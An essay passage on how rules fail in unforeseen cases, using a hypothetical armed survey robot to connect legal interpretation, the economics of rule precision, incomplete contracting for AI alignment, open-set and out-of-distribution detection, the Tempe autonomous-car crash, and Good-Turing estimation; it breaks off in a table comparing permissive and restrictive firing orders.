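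Fuller imagined a traveller who falls asleep in a station where sleeping is banned, and a truck mounted as a war memorial in a park where vehicles are banned. The legal scholar Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, prefers the station example. Someone could say that a truck on a pedestal is no longer a vehicle, in which case the rule's words and purpose agree. The traveller really is asleep, so the conflict between words and purpose is unavoidable. Schauer also thinks that Fuller's examples damage Fuller's theory. The truck is a striking case only because it is a vehicle whatever anyone wants to do with it. If the memorial had been a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought that the rule applied. Words therefore carry meaning from one context to another, and sometimes they lead to a bad result.

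The survey robot could face the kind of conflict Fuller describes when treating a human. Suppose it also carries a stun device, a crew member's heart has lost its rhythm, and only a shock strong enough to kill a healthy person might restore it. A robot that follows the purpose of the rule "never use lethal force on a human" will deliver the shock, but one that follows the exact wording may let the patient die.

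Reading the order by its purpose works here because everyone knows that it exists to keep humans alive. This helps less with the signalling creature. Operators who amended the order to avoid starting a war would want the robot to spare anything with powerful allies, while those who wanted to protect minds would want it to spare a creature without allies too. The amended order is compatible with both purposes, so a robot that tried to follow Fuller would have to guess which one its operators intended.

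### A rule as a generalisation

Schauer explained in his 1991 book *Playing by the Rules* why a rule's wording doesn't match its purpose. In one of his examples, a customer brings a dog into a restaurant, where it runs around and barks. The owner bans dogs to prevent nuisances, because dogs are more likely than most things to cause one. Her rule also keeps out quiet dogs, but it still lets in a noisy drunk.

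Let P be the set of cases that the rule's words pick out, and J the set that its purpose covers. The rule is too narrow where it misses part of J, and too broad where P extends outside J. Rule-makers choose P because it is easy to recognise and because cases in P are more likely than others to belong to J:

Pr(J | P) > Pr(J)

Because "more likely" does not mean "certain", a rule of this kind is bound to misfit its purpose somewhere. Even if it has fit every case so far, it may wrongly include or exclude a new kind of thing. The owner could avoid both errors by writing "no nuisances", which puts J itself into the rule. The operators could likewise write "never kill anything that it would be wrong to kill", but the robot would then have to work out for itself what is wrong, which is the task they wanted to spare it.

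*An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida, 2020) summarizes Schauer's reasons for keeping imperfect rules. Following the text takes less time and effort than looking for the best answer in every case. It can also lead to fewer mistakes overall. If a rule gives the wrong result in 3% of cases, and the person applying it would misjudge 5% without it, the rule is the better guide, even though each of its mistakes looks foolish. Clear wording also lets people with different values know what to expect from one another.

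These are good reasons to hold a survey robot to the text in familiar encounters, since it is probably a poor judge of purposes. They are weaker when the robot meets a kind of being that the rule was not written for. A rule's low error rate on the cases it was written for is little guide to how it will classify other kinds of being. The argument from predictability weakens less, because a crew who know that the robot will shoot at anything non-human that blocks its way can at least keep it indoors when strangers are about.

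### How people apply rules to odd cases

Hart and Fuller both relied on their readers' intuitions. Struchiner and colleagues collected such intuitions in four studies. In one of them, 272 volunteers read about the restaurant's ban on dogs and its purpose of preventing nuisances. Each volunteer judged four cases from a set of eight. For each one, they rated from 1 to 7 whether the thing was a dog and whether it bothered other customers, and answered yes or no to whether someone had broken the rule.

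| Case | Was it a dog? (average) | Did it bother customers? (average) | Said that the customer broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaving dog | 6.3 | 4.9 | 96% |
| Quiet dog | 6.1 | 2.6 | 90% |
| Guide dog | 6.5 | 2.5 | 48% |
| Stuffed dead dog | 5.0 | 3.1 | 44% |
| Robot dog | 2.3 | 4.6 | 27% |
| Cat | 1.7 | 3.8 | 23% |
| Goldfish | 1.4 | 2.2 | 7% |

The robot dog bothered customers almost as much as the misbehaving real one, but only about a quarter of the volunteers thought it broke the rule. The quiet dog hardly bothered anyone, yet 90% of the volunteers thought it broke the rule.

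A second study used four rules, including "no vehicles in the park", and varied separately whether someone broke the text and whether they defeated the purpose. Among its 200 volunteers, 93% saw a violation when both happened and 4% when neither did. When someone broke only the text, as with clean new shoes in a house that bans shoes, 62% saw a violation on average across the four rules. When someone defeated only the purpose, as with bare muddy feet, 22% did. The vehicle rule was the one exception. Its harmless vehicle was a toy car, which most people apparently didn't consider a vehicle.

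A later study with 364 people complicates this apparent support for Hart. When nobody asked them about blame, participants rated the two kinds of conflict almost equally as violations, at 3.46 out of 7 for breaking only the rule's text and 3.54 for defeating only its purpose. When they also had to say whether the person was morally blameworthy, the ratings were 4.58 and 3.45. Struchiner and colleagues suggest that people's moral view of an act affects their judgment of whether it broke the rule, unless they can express that view separately. The volunteers came mainly through social media, and many had legal training, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. But across these four everyday rules, readers split 62 to 38 over harmless breaches of the text, so the operators can't assume that their crew would read "anyone else you meet" as they do.

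Judges who want something firmer than intuition often consult a dictionary or search a corpus, a large collection of texts, to see how people use a word. Tobia (2020) tested both methods in *Testing Ordinary Meaning* by asking three groups, 206 people in all, about the same ten items. One group said whether each item was a vehicle. The second received a dictionary definition of "vehicle", and the third received data on the words that commonly appear near it. For these two groups, Tobia replaced "vehicle" with an invented word, "ailac", so that they couldn't rely on what they already knew.

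The two methods disagreed with ordinary judgments 20–35% of the time on average, and 80–100% of the time for the hardest items. The dictionary tended to make answers too broad, and some people who used it counted roller skates as vehicles. The corpus tended to make answers too narrow, because writers who mention a vehicle nearly always mean a car. Aeroplanes are hardly ever mentioned near the word "vehicle", but most people would call an aeroplane a vehicle. Tobia calls this mistake the Nonappearance Fallacy, the assumption that a use missing from the records lies outside the word's meaning. Lee and Mouritsen, who had championed the corpus method, replied in *The Corpus and the Critics* (2021) that he misstates their views, though they accept that his criticisms show the method needs refining.

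A robot's makers face the same choice between a definition and examples. A definition of "human" or "anyone" may cover too much, as with the roller skates, while a set of examples will leave things out, as with the aeroplanes. No collection of examples includes the signalling creature, but Tobia's result is a reason not to exclude it on those grounds.

Some American judges have put such questions to language models instead, asking about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and "physically restrained". *Prompting from the bench* (2025) argues that the models aren't ready for this, partly because their answers change with the phrasing of the question. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports early results in which the strongest models depend less on phrasing than smaller ones and agree with people to some extent, but still give implausible answers when they have to say yes or no. These tests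 use words that people use all the time, but nobody can run the same comparison for a kind of being that no one has discussed.

### What precision costs

If every wording fits some cases badly, the operators have to decide how much effort to put into a better one. A more precise rule costs more to write and can still be too narrow or too broad. In 1974, the economist Isaac Ehrlich and the legal scholar Richard Posner argued that rule-makers should keep refining a rule until the next refinement would cost more than the mistakes it prevents.

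Suppose that the robot has 1,000 encounters. Under the order "humans only", it kills 4 beings that the operators should have protected. Under "any living thing", it spares those 4 but refuses to use force in 36 cases where force would have been justified. Let W be the cost of one wrongful killing and R the cost of one wrongful refusal. The narrow rule costs 4W and the broad rule costs 36R, so the broad rule is better if

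4W > 36R, or W > 9R

It is better if one wrongful killing is worse than nine wrongful refusals. The figures are invented, so we should check how much the conclusion depends on them.

| Wrongful killings under "humans only" | Wrongful refusals under "any living thing" | The broad rule is better if one killing is worse than |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 9 refusals |
| 1 | 36 | 36 refusals |
| 12 | 36 | 3 refusals |
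| 4 | 8 | 2 refusals |
| 4 | 400 | 100 refusals |

The case with 8 refusals might arise if the operators add an exception for charging animals. The case with 400 might arise if the robot meets insects every day and won't clean its lenses. The comparison depends only on the ratio of the two kinds of mistake, not on the total of 1,000 encounters. The operators can estimate only one side of that ratio, because a month of records would show how often the robot has to deal with bears and insects but not how often it will meet beings that nobody has met.

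The calculation also treats all refusals alike, though some may lead to a death. Suppose that a crew member dies in 2 of the 36 refusals, that each death is as bad as a wrongful killing, and that the other 34 refusals only leave a lens dirty. The broad rule is then better if 4W > 2W + 34R, which means that a wrongful killing has to be worse than 17 dirty lenses. Nearly everyone would agree that it is. But if 4 of the refusals lead to a death, the broad rule is worse however little a dirty lens matters. The result therefore depends far more on rare cases like the bear than on common ones like the insect.

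A more precise rule might do better than both "humans only" and "any living thing". Suppose that protecting "any living thing larger than a hand, unless it is attacking someone" leads to 1 wrongful killing and 10 wrongful refusals, for a total harm of W + 10R. If W is nine times R, the total is 19R, compared with 36R for each of the simple rules. The operators should then pay for the extra drafting and better sensors if that expense is less bad than 17 wrongful refusals. Leaving that expense aside, the precise rule is the best of the three when W is between about 3.3 and 26 times R. Below that range "humans only" is better, and above it "any living thing" is better.

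In 1992 the legal economist Louis Kaplow asked when rule-makers should work out in advance what a law requires. He calls a law a rule if it settles this beforehand, as a speed limit does, and a standard if it leaves a court to decide afterwards, as a ban on "excessive speed" does. Working out a rule takes a lot of effort, but only once, while a standard takes some effort every time someone applies it. Rules therefore suit situations that are common and alike, and standards suit those that are rare and varied.

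On this reasoning, a rule should cover bears and insects, while a standard such as "don't kill without a very good reason" should cover the signalling creature, which may turn up once or never. But Kaplow had in mind standards that a court applies after the act. That works for fining a driver weeks later, but it can do nothing for a creature the robot has already killed. Someone has to apply the standard before the robot fires, so leaving the question until later saves little effort.

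### Clauses for things nobody can describe

Adding more clauses doesn't solve this problem, even if the list grows from five to 500. The operators could write one clause for talking machines, another for creatures that signal, and another for things that drift, but each clause has to describe what it covers, and nobody can describe a kind of being they don't know to expect.

The difficulty extends to the robot's own reasoning. In 1998 the economists Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved that the standard way of modelling knowledge has no room for unawareness. Such a model starts from a list Ω of every state the world might be in. An event E is a set of those states. Let K(E) be the states in which an agent knows that E holds, and U(E) the states in which E has never crossed the agent's mind. They made three assumptions about unawareness:

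- An agent who is unaware of E doesn't know E, and doesn't know that it doesn't know E.
- An agent never knows that it is unaware of E in particular.
- An agent who is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Suppose also that the agent always knows the one thing that is true in every state, namely that the world is in one of the states on the list. Then

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

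An agent that is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E, so it doesn't know that it lacks knowledge of its unawareness. But no agent ever knows about its own unawareness, so this lack of knowledge holds in every state on the list. The agent knows whatever holds in every state, and must therefore know that it lacks this knowledge, which contradicts the first step. So there is no state in which the agent is unaware of anything.

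A robot built on this model can be unsure which item on its list it is looking at, but it can't represent the possibility that the list is incomplete. Adding an item called "something else" would let it do so, but that item contains no information about what the being is like, so it wouldn't help the robot work out what would hurt such a being or how much its death would matter.

In 2013, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed reverse Bayesianism, a rule for how an agent should change its beliefs when it discovers a new possibility. The agent takes some probability away from the old possibilities but keeps their relative sizes. Suppose the robot thinks a drifting object is debris with probability 60%, a balloon with 30% and a crewed vehicle with 10%. It then learns that some animals here can float, and gives that possibility 20%. The others shrink to 48%, 24% and 8%, still in the ratio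 6 to 3 to 1. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get. It also applies only after the discovery, so if the robot learns about floating animals by examining one it has shot, the rule could not have prevented that shooting.

The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield connected this branch of economics with robots in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). They compare a contract with a reward function, which sets a learning system's goal by assigning a number to every action in every situation. Contracts have gaps because people can't think of everything, drafting takes time, courts can't check some conditions, and the parties sometimes prefer to settle a matter later. Nearly all of these reasons have counterparts in robot design. They conclude that a wrongly specified reward is "routine, predictable,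 and largely unavoidable".

"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" discusses why incomplete contracts work so well for people. In its example, borrowed from an earlier paper on AI safety, a robot earns a reward for moving boxes across a room. When a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't mention vases. A human mover whose contract doesn't mention vases either will walk around it, because law and custom have added that term to her contract. She knows that her employer could charge her for the damage, that other people would think badly of her, and that she would feel ashamed.

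Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want robots to do something similar by predicting how a community would judge an action. They think building in one community's values is as hopeless as writing a complete contract. The right answer about the vase changes if the boxes hold urgent medical supplies, and perhaps again if the vase is sacred.

This would help the survey robot with the talking machine, since people have long-standing customs about damaging a stranger's property. The signalling creature is a harder case, because no community has had to judge how someone treated one before. The robot could predict what people would say if they heard about the shooting, and I suspect many would be horrified. But the restaurant study found people almost evenly split about a guide dog, an animal they know well, so they may not agree about the creature either.

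### Planning for outcomes instead of kinds

In 1999 the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued that people can sometimes plan for a situation without being able to describe it. Suppose that a buyer and a seller can't describe the product they will trade next year because nobody has invented it. They may still be able to foresee what it might be worth to the buyer and cost the seller, and how likely each possibility is. If so, they can agree on a procedure now. Once the product exists, both of them describe it and report its value and cost, and the contract sets penalties that make honest reporting the more profitable choice. Under Maskin and Tirole's assumptions, they end up no worse off than if they had described every possible product in advance. Other economists replied that the two sides might later agree to drop the penalties, and that a procedure that relies on them could then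 break down.

The operators could borrow the idea by writing "never kill anything whose death would be about as bad as a human's". This wording isn't limited to any species, shape or behaviour, so it covers the signalling creature, if its death would be that bad, even if nobody had imagined such a creature. That makes it better than a longer list of kinds.

Wording the order in terms of outcomes spares its authors from describing unknown beings, but whoever applies the order then has the harder task of judging how bad a death would be. In Maskin and Tirole's setting, both parties learn the values once the product exists, and the procedure only has to make them tell the truth. At the station, the creature probably has the most at stake, but it isn't party to any agreement and may be unable to report what is at stake for it. The operators may still be unsure after studying it for a long time,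 since how much a death matters is partly a question of values that they can't measure, and the robot may have less than a minute to decide.

### What "lethal" means for an unstudied body

"Lethal" has the same gap as "human" and "anyone", because whether an amount of force is lethal depends on the body that receives it. A stun device is reasonably safe for most people because its makers chose the current with human hearts and muscles in mind. NATO's definition of a non-lethal weapon reflects this, since it refers to a low probability of killing or permanently injuring "personnel". The stun device's charge might kill a creature with a tenth of a human's mass or a very different nervous system, or wipe the talking machine's memory.

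Even among ordinary mammals, a drug dose that is safe for one species can be far more than enough to kill another. Vets use etorphine, a powerful opioid, to immobilise elephants, and an accidental scratch with a loaded needle can kill the vet. An order that permitted "the dose that safely stops an elephant" would permit giving a human a lethal dose.

Wildlife researchers have measured something close to the robot's problem. In 2006 the veterinarian Jon Arnemo and colleagues reported capture deaths among large wild mammals in long-running Scandinavian projects. The death rate was below 1% for moose and brown bears, and roughly 3–4% for wolverines, lynx and wolves. The teams meant all these animals to survive and chose drugs and doses for each species. The rates aren't directly comparable, because the teams caught different species in different ways, and some animals died of injuries or drowning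 rather than from the drug. The number of wolves was also small. Even so, death rates differed several-fold among mammals that vets knew well. For a creature nobody has studied, the operators have no reason to expect a rate anywhere near these.

They couldn't find out quickly either. If a stun charge kills 1% of a certain kind of creature, the chance that n of them all survive is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% only when n reaches 299. The station would therefore need records of about 300 stunned creatures, with no deaths, to show with 95% confidence that the death rate was under 1%, and it has no records at the first encounter.

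Rewording the prohibited act leaves a choice between a ban that is too narrow and one that is too broad. If the operators list forbidden means, such as the gun and the stun device, the robot's floodlight or the heat of its motor might still kill a creature adapted to darkness or cold. If they forbid anything that might kill the creature, the robot could hardly move, since its lights, its radio and its weight on the ground might all be lethal.

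It might be more useful to rank the robot's actions by how much energy or material they put into the target's body: waiting first, then light and sound, then a push, and finally the stun charge and the bullet. This ranking will be wrong for some bodies, such as one that light destroys, but it still gives the robot an order in which to try things without anyone having to know at what point force becomes lethal.

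## How a robot can tell that it has met something new

The robot can start with its gentlest action only if it detects that the body in front of it is unfamiliar. If its software labels the signalling creature a bear, the robot will follow its operators' instructions for bears. Ordinary recognition software easily makes this mistake because it must give every object one of its existing labels.

### One image and three labels

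Suppose that the robot photographs the signalling creature. A typical image classifier first turns the picture into a long list of numbers called features, which measure patterns such as fur or an upright outline. It then combines the features into one raw score, or logit, for each label. Finally, a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If zₖ is the raw score for label k, then

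P(k) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the labels. Say there are three labels, and the creature's fur and bulk give "bear" the highest score.

| Label | Raw score z | exp(z) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | 3 | 20.1 | 84.4% |
| Human | 1 | 2.7 | 11.4% |
| Clutter | 0 | 1.0 | 4.2% |

The formula divides each number by the total, so the probabilities add up to 100% and leave nothing for "none of these". The 84.4% means only that "bear" is the best of the three labels, if one of them is right.

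Softmax also discards how well the image matched any label. Scores of −3, −5 and −6 would mean that all three labels fit badly, but they give the same percentages as 3, 1 and 0 because only the differences between scores matter. The percentage for the top label can even rise as the creature gets stranger. If its features were twice as pronounced, unlike those of any real bear, and every score doubled to 6, 2 and 0, the probability of "bear" would rise to 98%.

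### Leaving room for unknown kinds

*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) pointed out that researchers had tested almost all their vision software on closed sets, in which every kind of object in the test also appears in the training data. In open-set recognition, the software may encounter kinds of object that it has no label for.

Scheirer and colleagues called this danger open space risk, which measures how much of the range that a label covers lies far from any training example. Suppose a classifier uses only weight and has learned from bears of 90 to 400 kg that anything above 90 kg is a bear. It would also label a five-tonne animal a bear, although the training data contain no information about animals that heavy. Scheirer and colleagues wanted software that keeps this risk low while still recognising the known kinds. In the example, the designer could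 limit "bear" to weights between 80 and 450 kg and let the software reject everything else.

Bendale (2016) adapted the idea to neural networks with a component called OpenMax. It records the typical pattern of activity near the end of the network for each label, and how far genuine examples stray from it. If an image gets a high score for "bear" but its pattern is unlike those of real bears, OpenMax moves part of the score to an extra label, "unknown", which then gets a share of the total probability. This removed many obvious errors, and it provably limits open space risk. OpenMax can't flag a new creature whose pattern falls inside the range for bears.

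Gunther (2017) uses "unknown unknowns" in a looser sense, for people who were not in a face-recognition system's training data, and "known unknowns" for people who were in the data but whom the system is not meant to identify. The shop dummies in the robot's training photographs are known unknowns. Designers can practise on them, but success with dummies is only weak evidence that the robot will recognise the signalling creature as something new.

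### Three ways to score novelty

A novelty detector usually scores how unusual an input is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Most methods base the score on confidence, distance or density.

The simplest method takes the highest probability in the classifier's output as a confidence score and treats the input as new if that score is low. A variant uses the highest raw score instead, which keeps the information lost when softmax converts raw scores into probabilities.

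A distance score compares the input's features with those of the training examples. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance. If f is the input's list of features, μₖ the average list for label k, and Σ a table of how the features vary together among known examples, then

D² = minₖ (f − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μₖ)

Dividing by the usual variation means that an odd value counts for more in a feature that hardly varies among known things.

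A density score comes from a model that estimates p(x), how common an input x is in the training data. An input with a low p(x) counts as new.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that none of these scores measures what people want to know, which is whether an input comes from a different population than the training data. (Such an input is "out of distribution".)

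Low confidence means that the robot can't choose between known labels, which happens even with an ordinary photograph of a human standing next to a bear. Li and colleagues tested whether confidence scores could distinguish familiar photographs containing several objects the classifiers had labels for from photographs of objects they had no labels for. The scores reached only about 0.6 on a standard measure, the chance that a new item gets a higher novelty score than a known one, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The opposite mistake is also common. The classifiers were as confident about pictures of striped textures, which they had no label for, as about objects they had labels for.

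Distance fails when the classifier never had to learn the features that distinguish the new thing from what it was trained on. In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network could tell cats from trucks without learning what distinguishes cats from dogs, so the features of the two animals overlapped. The Mahalanobis score was 0.537, barely better than chance. On larger networks, keeping only the most useful features raised the score by more than ten percentage points on average. But the useful features were different for each set of new objects, so a designer would have to know the new objects in advance to choose the features.

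Li and colleagues show that density isn't enough to identify new animals, though it looks like a more principled choice. Suppose that a measurement averages 0 among known animals and 2 among new ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. An accurate model of the known animals gives values near 0 the highest density, so it flags values far from 0 in either direction. It ranks a new animal as stranger than a known one about 86% of the time. An absurd model centred on enormous negative values does better, at about 92%, because it treats higher values as stranger and the new animals tend to have higher values. To pick the better detector, a designer has to know whether new animals' values are likely to be higher or lower than those of known ones, and a more accurate model of the known animals won't provide that information.

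### Larger models and longer lists

A classifier trained with an extra label for "anything else" can still fail on new things that don't resemble that label's examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its examples of anything else. The network correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Even if the station's makers used statues, drones and penguins as examples, the signalling creature might still look more like a bear than like any of them.

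More training data helps, but slowly. Even the largest network that Li and colleagues tested, trained on images from across the internet, left an error of over 5% that no method using its features could remove. Some designers instead train several networks and treat disagreement between their outputs as a sign of something new. But training the networks on more examples of known kinds makes their outputs agree more, and they may then also agree more about something that was in none of the training data.

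Vision-language models still need a list, but the user can write it. They learn from huge collections of captioned pictures, and users can ask them to look for anything they can put into words. The model then picks whichever of the user's descriptions fits best. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, found that such models often give objects that aren't on the list the name of something that is. Settings that found most of the listed objects also produced a great many wrong labels, and avoiding those errors meant missing many listed objects. Adding more and more descriptions made the results worse.

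Newer models can describe a picture in sentences without choosing from a list of labels, and one might well call the signalling creature "an unfamiliar animal", which would be better than "bear". The robot would still need a way to decide from that description whether to use its gun, and the order mentions only "a human" and "anyone else".

### Missed novelties and false alarms

Designers have to set a threshold for any score they choose. With a low threshold, the robot detects more new things but also mistakes more familiar ones, such as bears in bad light, for new. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, confidence scores then wrongly accepted more than 60% of new images as familiar.

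Suppose a robot has 10,000 encounters, 12 of them with something new, and its detector performs at those rates. It catches about 5 of the 12 new beings and misses the other seven. It also flags 5% of the 9,988 familiar things, or about 500. Only about one alarm in a hundred is correct, so the crew would probably stop checking the alarms within a week.

A detector's true error rates depend on what the robot meets. Something unlike anything in the training data is usually easier to detect than a close relative of a known animal. But new things are rare in any settled place, so most alarms would be false even with a much better detector.

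### What the theorems rule out

Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, show that some of the difficulty would remain with any method. Their paper extends *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, which they wrote with others in 2022. A task is learnable, roughly, if a single method can get as close as anyone likes to the lowest possible error rate in every allowed situation, given enough examples of the known kinds. They found a condition that every learnable task must meet, which amounts to having one rule that does as well as possible on known things and new things at once. They then proved several impossibility theorems.

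A simplified example shows the source of the trouble. The robot measures only an animal's height, and the heights of known animals are spread evenly between 100 and 200 cm. Half of the animals it will meet are new. The new ones are either all 180 to 200 cm tall or all 100 to 120 cm tall, and nobody knows which.

| Rule | Errors if the new animals are tall | Errors if they are short |
|---|---|---|
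| Flag 180–200 cm | 10% | 60% |
| Flag 100–120 cm | 60% | 10% |
| Flag both ranges | 20% | 20% |

The best rule for each case has a 10% error rate, but no single rule achieves that in both. The training data contain only known animals, so they would be the same in both cases, and measuring another million known animals wouldn't help.

Fang and colleagues add that the conditions behind some of their theorems may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, also think the earlier theory is too pessimistic, since detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish a strict standard, under which a single number of training examples has to be enough for every situation of a given type, from a looser one that lets the number differ between situations. Several tasks that are impossible under the strict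 standard become possible under the looser one, but operators may not be able to tell whether they have collected enough examples for the situation they are in.

### New in appearance and new in kind

Even with a perfect detector of unusual images, the operators would still not know whom to spare. The detector might flag a new species of beetle every day, as well as the human in the sealed suit, but miss the talking machine because that machine has the same body as the station's haulers.

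Engineers call a change of appearance a covariate shift and a change of kind a semantic shift. Li and colleagues warn that preparing a network for one can make it worse at handling the other. When they trained a network to give low-confidence answers on a large set of odd images, it got better at detecting most new kinds, but its accuracy on familiar objects in altered conditions fell by over 10%. A robot trained this way might detect the creature more often but recognise the human in the suit less often. If the robot is allowed by default to shoot whatever it can't identify, that human could lose their protection by being mistaken for something new.

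### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car running the company's own driving software struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how the car's software labelled her.

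| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
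| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software had a label for unknown objects, so it was open-set in a sense, but its designers hadn't given it a good way to handle them. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Each time an object's label changed, the software also stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict where it would go. The woman walked steadily across the road for more than five seconds, but the software repeatedly restarted its tracking as if she were a new object.

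The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Even that label might not have been enough, because the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. The software could predict that someone would jaywalk only by tracking them continuously under the label "pedestrian".

When the software recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The car hit her at 39 mph. It had first detected her from about 107 metres away, and from 45 mph it could have stopped in under 50 metres within its own braking limits.

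The NTSB instead gave the probable cause as the inattention of the operator in the driver's seat, who was looking at her phone. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The NTSB also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators. The people involved already knew that pedestrians might cross away from crossings, so this was not an unknown unknown to them, but nobody had put the possibility into the software. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators had met people crossing in this way, and their training covered it.

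Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, to expect pedestrians to cross anywhere, and to brake without the delay. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

The survey robot needs the first of these changes most. It can track something's position and speed without identifying it. A label that keeps changing may also be a useful sign that none of the labels fits, and the robot can notice the changes without a special detector.

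### Volvo and the kangaroos

Volvo's difficulty with kangaroos shows that a new kind of animal can cause a robot to make errors in measurement as well as in classification. Volvo had done its earlier research in Sweden, on large, slow animals such as moose, reindeer and cows, according to the World Economic Forum's *Kangaroos are confusing self-driving cars* (2017). Its cars judged an animal's distance using the ground as a reference. A kangaroo in mid-hop looks further away than it is, then closer when it lands, Volvo's technical manager in Australia told ABC News (2017).

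The geometry is simple. A camera at height h looks down at an animal's feet and assumes that they are on the ground. If the animal is really at distance d with its feet at height z, the line of sight passes under its feet and meets the ground at

d × h / (h − z)

If the camera is 1.4 m above the ground and a kangaroo 30 m away has its feet half a metre off the ground, the estimated distance is 30 × 1.4 / 0.9, or about 47 m. When the kangaroo lands, it seems to jump 17 m towards the car.

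Volvo Cars knew kangaroos were a hazard in Australia, where cars hit more than 20,000 a year, and sent safety experts to film them near Canberra so that it could build a detection system. After 18 months of study it still had no reliable one, but it had found the fault before its product depended on the system. The BBC's *Volvo's driverless cars 'confused' by kangaroos* reported that the manager said the problem wouldn't delay driverless cars in Australia.

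The fault arose because the method assumed that animals keep their feet on or near the ground, which had worked for every animal in the Swedish research. The drifting object at the station breaks the same assumption. If it floats higher than the robot's camera, the line of sight never meets the ground and the method gives no distance. (Air-defence radars have had a related problem, with filters that hid slow objects.) Adding a label for kangaroos or balloons wouldn't correct the distance, so the robot's makers would also need a second way to measure it, such as a laser.

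### Estimating the chance of something new

The operators might want to know how often the robot will meet a new kind of being. They can estimate this from the robot's log, using a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's.

Sampson's *Good–Turing Frequency Estimation* uses garden birds as its introductory example. Someone logs a thousand birds, of which 58 are blackbirds, and estimates the chance that the next one is a blackbird as 58 in 1,000. If they do this for every species they have logged, the chances add up to 100%, so, as with softmax, nothing is left for a nightingale that visits occasionally but hasn't appeared yet.

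The Good-Turing estimate works out how much to set aside. Suppose that each encounter is an independent draw from the same population and that pₖ is the chance that it is of kind k. The robot has had n encounters. For any one of them to be the only one of its kind, it has to be of some kind k and the other n − 1 must not be. The chance of this is

Σₖ pₖ (1 − pₖ)ⁿ⁻¹

This is also the chance that the last encounter is of a kind that none of the earlier ones belonged to. Since all n encounters have the same chance of being the only one of their kind, the expected number of kinds seen exactly once, N₁, is n times this sum. Turning that around gives

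chance that the next encounter is of an unseen kind ≈ N₁ / n

If a robot has had 10,000 encounters and has met 12 kinds exactly once, the estimated chance that its next encounter will be with an unseen kind is 12/10,000, or 0.12%. If that estimate is right, the chance of meeting at least one unseen kind in the next 1,000 encounters is 1 − 0.9988¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 70%.

Strictly, the formula estimates the chance for the last encounter, not the next one, but with 10,000 encounters the difference is tiny. In *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, McAllester and Schapire describe Good's estimate as nearly unbiased and calculate a margin of error for it. Twelve is a small count, and another 10,000 encounters in the same place could easily have produced eight or sixteen.

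The estimate also depends on the robot's recognition software. A closed-set classifier logs every unknown creature as a bear, a human or clutter. After 10,000 encounters it will probably have used all three labels many times and none exactly once, so the estimate will be zero. An operator who relied on it would conclude that the robot had nothing left to discover. Somebody has to sort the encounters into kinds first, perhaps by reviewing the photographs by hand.

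The estimate fails more seriously when the robot moves, because the derivation assumes that the next encounter comes from the same population as the earlier ones, and a new valley may have different animals. A robot that had logged 10,000 animals on Swedish roads would estimate the chance of meeting an unseen kind as close to zero, but the first animal it met on an Australian road might be a kangaroo. The population can also change while the robot stays in one place, as it did at the station when strangers arrived in the area.

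The operators can start a new log after each move. After the first encounter in a new valley, the estimate is 1/1, or 100%. If the robot has had 50 encounters there and 20 kinds have appeared exactly once, the estimate is 20/50, or 40%, and it will fall further as the robot becomes more familiar with the valley.

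## What the rule does when no category fits

A log can give the operators a rough idea of how often the robot will meet something new. They also have to decide what the robot does when that happens, because its code will either permit or forbid the shot even if nobody has chosen which.

### Two orders with opposite defaults

The operators could tell the robot, "You may fire at anything except the beings on this list." This order has a permissive default, since the robot may shoot whatever the list leaves out. They could instead tell it, "You may not fire at anything except the targets on this list," which has a restrictive default. The station's original order was permissive, and its list included only humans.

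Suppose the permissive list still contains only humans, and the restrictive list contains charging bears and loose debris on course to hit the station. The outcome depends on what is there and what the robot's software reports.

| What is there | What the software reports | Permissive order | Restrictive order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling creature | Unknown | May fire | Must hold fire |
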